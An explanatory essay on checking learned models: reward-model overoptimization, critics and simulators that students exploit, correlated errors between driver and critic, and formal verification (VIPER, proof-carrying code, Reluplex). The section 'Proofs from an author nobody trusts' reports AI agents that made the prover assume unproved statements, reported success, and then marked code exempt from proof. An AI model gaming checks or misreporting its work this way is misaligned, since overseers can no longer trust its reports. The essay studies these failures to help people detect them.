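A critic only approximates what people want, so a student optimised far enough against the critic's score will eventually get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. They used a critic with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large critic's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the small critics and tracked the true score.

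The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small critic's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, so that it measures how far optimisation has moved the model. The gain in true score fitted these formulas, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the critic:

$$\text{picking the best of } n \text{ answers: } R = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } R = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

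Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. The first formula peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The second formula peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Larger critics and more training data gave better results, but a critic trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the critic $k$ times during training should add $\beta d\ln k$ to the true score, though they didn't test this. Waymo's outer loop may bring a similar benefit if new road data also improve the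 Critic.

The gain from optimising against a critic grows slowly with the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the critic and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Engineers should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of $M$. Increasing $M$ from 10,000 to 100 million roughly doubles the $K$ that the critic can support and raises the gain by about 40%.

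These experiments all used text, so they can't show where the peak would be for a driving model. A poor critic may also produce no improvement. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model was the critic for a simulated robot learning to assemble a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded.

### The wrong drawer

Engineers usually check that a critic scores successes higher than failures, and that the student succeeds more often as it trains. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that a critic can pass both checks while teaching a robot a new fault. They trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a critic called Robometer that works from camera images. The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead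 also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the reward was the simulator's own record of task completion, successes rose by a similar amount and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a real robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% before training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's record.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Reinforcement learning makes an outcome more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace. If $p(c)$ is the original share of outcome $c$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation, the new share is proportional to

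$$p(c)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r}\mid c\big]$$

A rough calculation gives every outcome its average score and sets $\lambda$ to 2, which matches the overall size of the change. It predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, close to the observed rates. A student model learning to drive could go wrong in the same way if most of its early failures are stalls and crashes, because running a stop sign smoothly would score better than those failures.

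Engineers can use the same reasoning to check the critic before training. They run the untrained robot a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and see whether the critic scores a dangerous outcome above the attempts it could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine of the paper's studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. But engineers can only label failures they have thought of, so the check offers no protection against others. The researchers also repaired the scoring by returning every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original place after each simulated attempt, then rendering the images again for Robometer to score. The robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer.

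### Exploiting the simulator

A student can also earn high scores by exploiting errors in the simulated world. Singh trained simulators on recordings that contained 10,000 moments of steady walking and no falls. These simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of practice runs, but controllers that had practised in them fell in all 80 test runs. Those controllers had earned higher rewards during practice than a controller trained in a better simulator, which fell in 10% of its tests.

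More accurate predictions did not reliably produce working controllers. Singh adjusted the better simulator with new data and tested 18 of the resulting versions. All 18 predicted the robot's movements over short periods more accurately than the original, but 13 produced controllers that failed. A more useful test was to take a controller already known to walk well and run it in each simulator. The evidence is limited to one robot on flat ground, and Singh used a hand-built physics model in place of real hardware.

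*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the problem as a two-player game. One player looks for the controller whose real performance $V_\pi(M)$ differs most from its simulated performance $V_\pi(\hat M)$, and the other adjusts the simulator $\hat M$ to reduce that difference. *WoVR* (2026) uses a simpler remedy for robot arms. It starts practice runs close to the critical moments of a task, so that prediction errors have less time to build up and produce a simulated success that couldn't happen in reality.

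### Measuring realism

Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, argues that a simulator is realistic if the vehicle drives the same way in it as on the road. Urtasun heads Waabi, a company that develops driverless trucks. Waabi recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same driving software and compares the two paths:

$$\text{realism score} = (1-\text{average relative distance})\times 100$$

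Comparing matched drives is better than comparing overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality, but because it falsely detects pedestrians in one and mistakes scraps of tyre for obstacles in the other.

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, calls this a strong result whose significance is unclear without technical details. If 99 drives match perfectly and one is off by 30%, the average is still 99.7%, so a high score can hide a serious error. If "relative" means relative to the distance travelled, 0.3% of a 500-metre drive is 1.5 metres, enough to put a truck over a lane marking. Paired tests also require a real drive to copy, so they can't cover events too dangerous to stage. A high score for today's software may not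 hold for a student model that has learned to exploit the simulator's weaknesses over millions of simulated miles.

Matched tests can still uncover large errors. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a simulated vehicle spun at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at only 40, although neither set of data looked wrong by itself.

*Physical AI* (2026) explains that a few paired trials can also correct the results of many simulated ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated trials. Engineers then run 50 more trials both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 48 of the simulated trials and 44 of the real ones. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 88%.

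For some purposes, a simulator only needs to rank controllers correctly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real performance on four tasks, though scores were slightly higher in simulation. The controllers had learned by imitation, so they had less opportunity to exploit the simulator than controllers trained inside it by reinforcement learning.

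*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator could do well on one of these and badly on another, so a study that uses only one may miss part of the problem.

### When the driver, simulator and critic share a model

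Waymo describes its Driver, Simulator and Critic as "all fueled by the same underlying AI". In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Suppose the shared model mistakes deep standing water for wet road. The Driver enters the water, the Simulator lets the car through, and the Critic rates the drive as smooth and legal. Training then rewards the mistake, and the car passes every internal test.

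*世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in May 2026 because some couldn't avoid flooded roads, and again in June because some drove into closed construction zones. The recalls don't show that a shared blind spot was the cause, since a car can enter a closed zone either because it fails to detect the closure or because it detects it but ranks another risk higher.

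Waymo replies that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate Critic does help, because Waymo adapts it to a different task and it examines drives afterwards, when it has more time and can see what happened next. If the car hit something or another driver had to swerve, the log will probably show it. The Critic helps less with errors that leave no such trace. If the shared model mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin and the car passes too close without touching the child, later events give the Critic little evidence of the mistake.

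Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a driver and a critic each misjudge one dangerous situation in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one situation in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between language models' answers, both are wrong in about 250 situations in a million. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the rate for independent errors. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the correlation for Waymo's own models, and that correlation could be higher or lower than the one for language models.

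Using a critic from another company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues paired language models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, that share rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or a base design, and when both are accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. So improving a critic or replacing it with a better one may not make it independent.

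Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Evidence from outside the shared model is therefore more valuable than another internal check. Waymo uses expert judgement and reports from riders and the public. It has also built ReD, a model of a careful human driver, and *Waymo invente un "conducteur humain virtuel" pour tester ses voitures autonomes* (Servan, 2026) reports that the company compares its robotaxis' reactions with ReD's. People could test the Critic directly by reviewing a random sample of the drives it had approved, though the sample would have to be very large to show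 that the Critic rarely misses an error. The reviewers would need to watch the raw camera footage, because a list of the objects the shared model had detected would omit anything it had missed.

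## Turning what a large model knows into a form people can check

A student model trained on a large model's answers or scores is usually another neural network, so whoever has to vouch for it can do little except test it. Engineers can instead use the large model to produce something people can read or prove things about, such as a decision tree, a short list of rules, or a program with a proof.

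### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs, such as whether a ball is to the left of a paddle, and ends in an action. Software can prove things about a tree quickly, because the tree divides the possible inputs into simple regions and applies one rule in each. But trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a neural network first and then copy it into a tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, builds on DAgger. It needs the teacher's action $a^*$ in each situation $s$, and also $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and following the teacher afterwards. It works in rounds:

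1. Run the current controller several times and record the situations it gets into. The controller is the teacher in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each situation with the teacher's action and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all these examples, choosing each with probability proportional to $w(s)=Q(s,a^*)-\min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Train a tree on that set with a standard tree-learning method.
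5. After the last round, keep the best tree.

The weight $w(s)$ is the difference between the teacher's values for the best and worst available actions. Suppose that on an empty road the teacher's values are 100 for keeping speed and 99 for slowing down, so the weight is 1. With a child in the road, they are 100 for braking and 0 for keeping speed, so the weight is 100. VIPER draws the example with the child 100 times as often, so if the tree is limited to a few questions, training will use them to get cases like this right.

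DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. Bastani and colleagues show that this can favour a poor student, using an artificial example that works like a corridor. The teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the turning, but gets nothing. Counting disagreements favours this student over one that always walks right, which disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another prize worth nearly as much.

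With the weights, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ now measures errors by their cost. DAgger's extra factor $u$, which made its guarantee useless when one wrong action could ruin a run, has gone. A student that is accurate in the critical situations can make many harmless errors elsewhere. The mathematics doesn't strictly cover trees, though, so for VIPER itself it is a motivation and not a proof. The weights also come from the teacher. If the network underestimates how dangerous an action is, VIPER will give that situation too little attention.

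| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A decision tree trained with DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, ten times as many as one trained with VIPER. Both trees took as input seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which other software had extracted from the screen images.

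### What the proofs covered

In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle, and the physics is known exactly. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the paddle never misses. They assumed that the ball starts in the top half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1, so it must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses. They wrote "the ball does not come back" as a set of inequalities and used a solver to look for a starting position that satisfied them.

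The solver found a case in which the tree loses, even though the tree had played perfectly in testing. When the ball starts close to a side wall, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, which leads to a safer move in that region, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each proof took less than five seconds. The original network didn't have this fault, so the copying had introduced it, but nobody could say whether the network had other faults.

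The proofs for the pole were weaker. One showed that it stays up, but only for ten steps and with simplified physics. The researchers also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its target. The usual method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a sticky bowl. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. Both had still earned perfect scores, because the score only required the pole not to fall below a certain height. The researchers had to switch to a classical controller as the teacher before they could prove that the new tree was stable, and the proof covered only a small region around the target, again with approximate physics.

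The researchers had no model of Atari Pong's physics, so they could prove only that small changes to the inputs don't change the decision tree's action. Each proof took under three seconds for the five game positions they tested. A tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the positions and reached the one-hour limit on the fifth.

A decision tree can be easy to verify formally and still be unreadable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always list the rules behind a single VIPER decision but could not work through a deep tree unaided. Some of the size is avoidable, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

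### Simple models that a language model has improved

Simple models do badly on text because they know nothing about language. One that has learned from its training data that "poor" is a bad sign in a film review will learn nothing about "dreadful" if that word never came up. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, use a language model to supply the missing knowledge. In their method Aug-Linear, the language model converts each word or short phrase $x_i$ separately into a list of numbers $\phi(x_i)$, and training finds a single set of weights $w$:

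$$\text{score}=b+w\cdot\sum_i\phi(x_i)=b+\sum_i w\cdot\phi(x_i)$$

Because the lists are added up, each phrase contributes a single score, $w\cdot\phi(x_i)$. Engineers can compute these scores once, store them in a dictionary and discard the language model. To classify a text, they then only need to look up its phrases and add their scores. In one film-review model, "not bad" has a positive score even though "not" and "bad" both have negative ones.

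Their other method, Aug-Tree, improves a decision tree. When the usual algorithm picks a phrase to ask about, GPT-3 suggests about 100 similar ones, and Aug-Tree adds to the question any that don't make it less useful on the training data.

Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy on four text datasets, compared with 83.4% for the best ordinary transparent model. BERT, the network that supplied the lists of numbers, reached 92.9% after further training on each task, so Aug-Linear closed a little less than half of the gap between the other two. An auditor can look up any phrase in Aug-Linear's dictionary but will not read them all, because one of the film-review datasets contains about 195,000 different phrases of up to three words.

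Later methods have the language model write whole rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, show a language model up to 100 labelled examples and ask for one rule, written as a short piece of code. Their program, CLIPPER, then tests the rule on all the training data. If the rule covers a share $p$ of the data that belongs to the class it is looking for and a share $q$ that doesn't, its weight is roughly

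$$\alpha=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

A rule with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.05$ gets a weight of about 0.7. CLIPPER drops rules that don't help, then gives more importance to the examples that the rules so far get wrong and requests another rule. The finished model typically has 5 to 14 rules and adds up the weights of those that apply.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, do something similar for checklists that doctors can use at the bedside. The language model never sees patients' records, only descriptions of the variables and summary statistics. It proposes rules, and an ordinary program discards those that predict poorly or duplicate others. Another language model removes rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles the checklist. One of the results predicts death from cystic fibrosis. A patient gets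 one point for each of these:

- lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best in five years
- lung function is at most 50% of the predicted value
- lung function is at most 30% of the predicted value
- the patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

Two points mean high risk. Anyone reading the list can see that a patient whose lung function is 30% or lower counts as high-risk whatever else is true of them, and a doctor who disagrees can say so.

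Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues measured how often a checklist ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Their checklists averaged 0.71 over eight tasks, but the average fell to 0.59 when they let the language model write checklists without testing its rules on data. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) reports a similar contrast in credit scoring. A language model that judged applicants directly was close to chance and called 81% of them risky when only half were. A readable set of rules built from features suggested by a language model did not have this bias. A large model may therefore be more useful for suggesting what to look at than for labelling the training data.

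### When a simple model needs no teacher

If the data determine which rules are kept, the language model may not be needed at all. Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further. It questions whether a black box is ever necessary for such decisions and argues that most people never even try to build an interpretable model. On this view, anyone who wants to use an opaque model should first have to show that no interpretable one performs as well.

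Much of Rudin's criticism is aimed at simple models that people build to explain a black box, because these can misdescribe what the black box does. A VIPER tree avoids this problem because it replaces the network, so its own rules produce the decisions. But if engineers could have learned an equally good tree directly from the data, they did not need the network as a teacher.

In a fairly clean test, Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with an ordinary rule learner that uses the same procedure but finds each rule by statistical search.

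| Data | Training examples | Error without a language model | Error with a language model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables (income, credit, strokes and others) | 100 | 26.2% | 24.8% |
| Tables | 2,000 | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| Short texts (spam and reviews) | 50 | 34.2% | 29.3% |
| Short texts | 750 | 26.0% | 16.4% |

For tables, the language model helped only when examples were scarce. A version of CLIPPER that also received summary statistics stayed ahead for longer, but it too fell behind at 2,000 examples. Part of the benefit came from knowing what the columns meant, since CLIPPER's error rose by about one percentage point when the researchers replaced the names in the tables with meaningless codes. The medical checklists fit the same pattern. They averaged 0.71, slightly worse than an ordinary decision tree at 0.73 and a standard statistical model at 0.72. Those two models didn't need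 a language model, though they were harder to use at a bedside.

For text, Rudin's claim has not held so far. The language model in CLIPPER made a large difference, which grew with more data. Part of that difference may be because the language model had already been trained on the texts. On a dataset whose labels came out after its training ended, the errors were much closer, at 6.9% and 8.4%. Even with help from a language model, Aug-Linear stayed about five points behind an opaque network. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) gets close to opaque models on three clinical tasks by scoring each part of a patient's record separately and adding the scores. A doctor can see how much each part mattered, but not how the language model arrived at each score.

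Control tasks are harder to classify. When Bastani and colleagues trained a tree to balance the cart and pole without copying a network, it scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER, which copies a network, found a perfect tree with three nodes. As with Ba and Caruana's speech networks, the teacher helped to find a solution that a simpler model could already represent. Better search methods may remove that advantage, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* already optimises trees directly.

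Two models whose average accuracy differs by 1% can differ far more in rare cases, so calling them "as accurate" as each other can also be misleading. None of these comparisons measured rare cases separately, although *The Secrets of Machine Learning* itself says that in high-stakes decisions even one false negative may be too many.

### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

A large model can also write an ordinary program, which may be too long for anyone to review. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how to run a program safely without trusting whoever wrote it. The user publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what programs may do. The program's author supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer works out from the program what needs proving, checks that the proof establishes it, and then runs the program as often as needed without further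 checks.

This works because checking a proof is a simple mechanical task, even when finding it is very hard. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The user has to trust only the small checking program and the policy, not the author, whether that is a careless or malicious person or a neural network.

The policy may require less than the user wants. In one of Necula's examples, a hand-written function adds up a list of numbers. The proof guarantees that the function reads only memory it is allowed to and that any result is a whole number, but not that the result is the correct sum.

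Language models have quickly become better at writing programs with proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code that provably met them. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, where much of the proving is automatic, and in 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. On an older Dafny test, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

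Those were mostly small tasks. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and prove 43 whole software packages in Lean. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 packages within the 90 minutes allowed. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. In a controller that has to respond within milliseconds, such a change could be dangerous unless the specification included a time limit.

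Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language for high-integrity systems. The software included encryption routines and a secure messaging client, and an automatic prover checked 49,280 statements about it. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable job. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it won't crash or read the wrong memory, not that it computes the right result.

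The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove some statements, it added instructions for the prover to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp noticed both tricks by reading the code. He couldn't automatically ban exemptions because some parts of the software, such as its network connections, needed them.

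Other mistakes got past the prover without any cheating. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed and the opening exchange with another computer succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The specification didn't give the correct order, so the prover couldn't check it.

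Agents can also build the checking tools. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that wrote verified checkers for the results of automatic solvers, so users no longer have to trust the solvers. It concludes that specifications "are where human attention now belongs". Specifications are still a lot to read, with an average of 63 per package in *Vero*. Manual review can also miss errors, as Ye and colleagues found with their own specifications and reference programs.

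### Certificates for controllers

A barrier certificate is often the equivalent of a safety proof for a machine that moves. It is a function $B$ that is zero or negative in every state where the system can start, positive in every unsafe state, and unable to rise above zero while the controller is running. If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

Take a car that must not cross a stop line. It is $x$ metres from the line, travels at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$ metres per second squared. A suitable certificate is its stopping distance minus the distance left:

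$$B=\frac{v^2}{2a}-x$$

At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the line, with $a=5$, the stopping distance is 40 metres and $B$ is 40 − 60 = −20. While the car brakes at rate $a$, its stopping distance and its distance to the line shrink by the same amount, so $B$ stays constant. A controller that brakes at least this hard whenever $B$ reaches zero will therefore never cross the line, however opaque the system that drives the car the rest of the time.

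Certificates for complicated systems are hard to find but much easier to check. The usual method searches for the certificate and some auxiliary quantities at once, using equations that multiply these unknowns together. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) trained a language model to propose the certificate. Once the certificate is fixed, standard software can solve the remaining problem quickly and reliably. The check rejects bad proposals, so they do no harm. They report that this approach is several orders of magnitude faster than the traditional method. *LLM2Cert* (2026) also uses a language model to write certificates, and checks them with automatic solvers and Lean.

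### Guaranteed safety and its assumptions

Some researchers want to extend this approach to much more powerful AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that even an inscrutable system should have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a broader framework that combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. Developers would have to provide such guarantees before using a system above some level of risk or capability. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to develop the necessary tools.

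Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal keeps the large model in operation and uses the proof checker to check it at runtime. Necula's scheme checks the proof once, before the program runs, so the large model can be used only during development. Checking once takes less computation and adds no delay, but the proof has to cover every situation in which the program will run, whereas a proof for a single action has to cover only the current situation.

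Both versions depend on the specification and the model of the world being right. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. For a car, much more ordinary assumptions will fail first, such as how well the tyres grip the road. On ice, the car in the example might slow at only 2 metres per second squared, so the proof would still be correct but would no longer apply to it. If the car started braking 40 metres from the line, as the certificate allows, it would cross the line at about 56 kilometres an hour.

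Engineers can allow for this by proving safety for the worst grip they expect. With $a=2$ the car has to start braking 100 metres from the line, which is needlessly cautious on a dry road. Engineers can also measure the grip during operation and slow the car when it is poor. The proof at least makes the assumption explicit, so they know what to measure.

Perception is harder to formalize. An engineer can write "never cross the line" as a formula in $x$ and $v$, but nobody has a formula for which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. A proof can therefore show that a car will stop for every pedestrian on its list of detected objects, but the list comes from an opaque network that may leave someone out.

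## What auditing a small model can and cannot show

The simplest way to check a small model is to run it many times and count its failures. This takes far too long when the system must almost never fail.

Suppose a system fails with the same small probability $p$ in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident about $p$ after such a run, engineers rule out every value that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

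$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$, the same limit as for test cases without an error. Statisticians call this limit the rule of three. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous operation for one copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies.

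Testing is too slow to confirm very low failure rates, even in software without neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would have to test one copy for 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

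Fixing errors as they turn up doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed its bugs. To reach the target, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. A neural network is likely to do worse, because retraining it to fix one error can introduce others. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

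Cars have a less demanding target, because human drivers crash fairly often. Americans have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that a driverless car would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* puts the distance at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what the test is meant to show, and concludes that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence. Matching the human injury rate would take fewer miles to show, because injuries are more common. RAND counted 78 per 100 million miles in 2015, so by the rule of three, fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough.

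Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so a large operator can collect evidence on this scale. But it has to put the cars on public roads to do so, and strictly speaking the count restarts with every new software version.

### Testing a small model faster

A small model has an advantage in testing because a computer can run it much faster than real time. To meet Butler and Finelli's target, a flight-control system that makes ten decisions a second must fail no more than about three times in $10^{15}$ decisions. By the rule of three, showing this takes about $10^{15}$ decisions without a failure. A network with 13,000 parameters needs roughly 26,000 arithmetic operations per decision, so a graphics card that does 26 trillion operations a second could finish the test in under two weeks. The same card would need more than 20,000 years to test a model with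 10 billion parameters.

Two things limit this advantage. The test inputs have to occur about as often as they would in real flights, or the measured failure rate will apply to different conditions. Something also has to check whether each of the $10^{15}$ answers was right. Butler and Finelli point out that checking often takes longer than running the program. It is feasible when it can be automated, for example with a formula or a table of correct answers, but not when a person has to look at each picture.

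Evidence from the model's structure can avoid both problems. A proof covers every input in a region, including those that come up once in a billion hours.

### Compressing a collision-avoidance table

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system under development to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It takes readings such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers worked out the advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in certified aircraft hardware.

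*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. The table served as the teacher, though it was not an AI model. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. It has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 units in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters. It gives each advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

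Certifiers had previously relied on tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If no test failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below two in a million encounters. A lookup table has a finite number of entries, so certifiers could also check each one, but a network also gives answers for every value between those entries.

### How a verifier works

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. This function, $\max(0,x)$, is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A verifier looks for an input that would violate the property. If it can show that there is none, it has proved the property.

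Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

An engineer wants to prove that the output $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Neither unit can exceed 1, but this only proves that $y$ can't exceed 2. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, $h_2$ is zero and $y=x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero and $y=-x$, which is at most 1. Since $y$ is at most 1 in both cases, it never exceeds 1.5.

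Once the verifier has decided whether each unit is on or off, the network is a simple linear function, and standard methods can solve it. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their program, Reluplex, works in practice because it delays splitting units into on and off cases for as long as it can. It keeps calculating tighter limits on each unit's output, and these limits often show that a unit must be on or must be off. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

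### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. These four show the range of results.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
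| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample in the one network checked |

The counterexample took 11 hours to find. It was an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, so the error came from the compression. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

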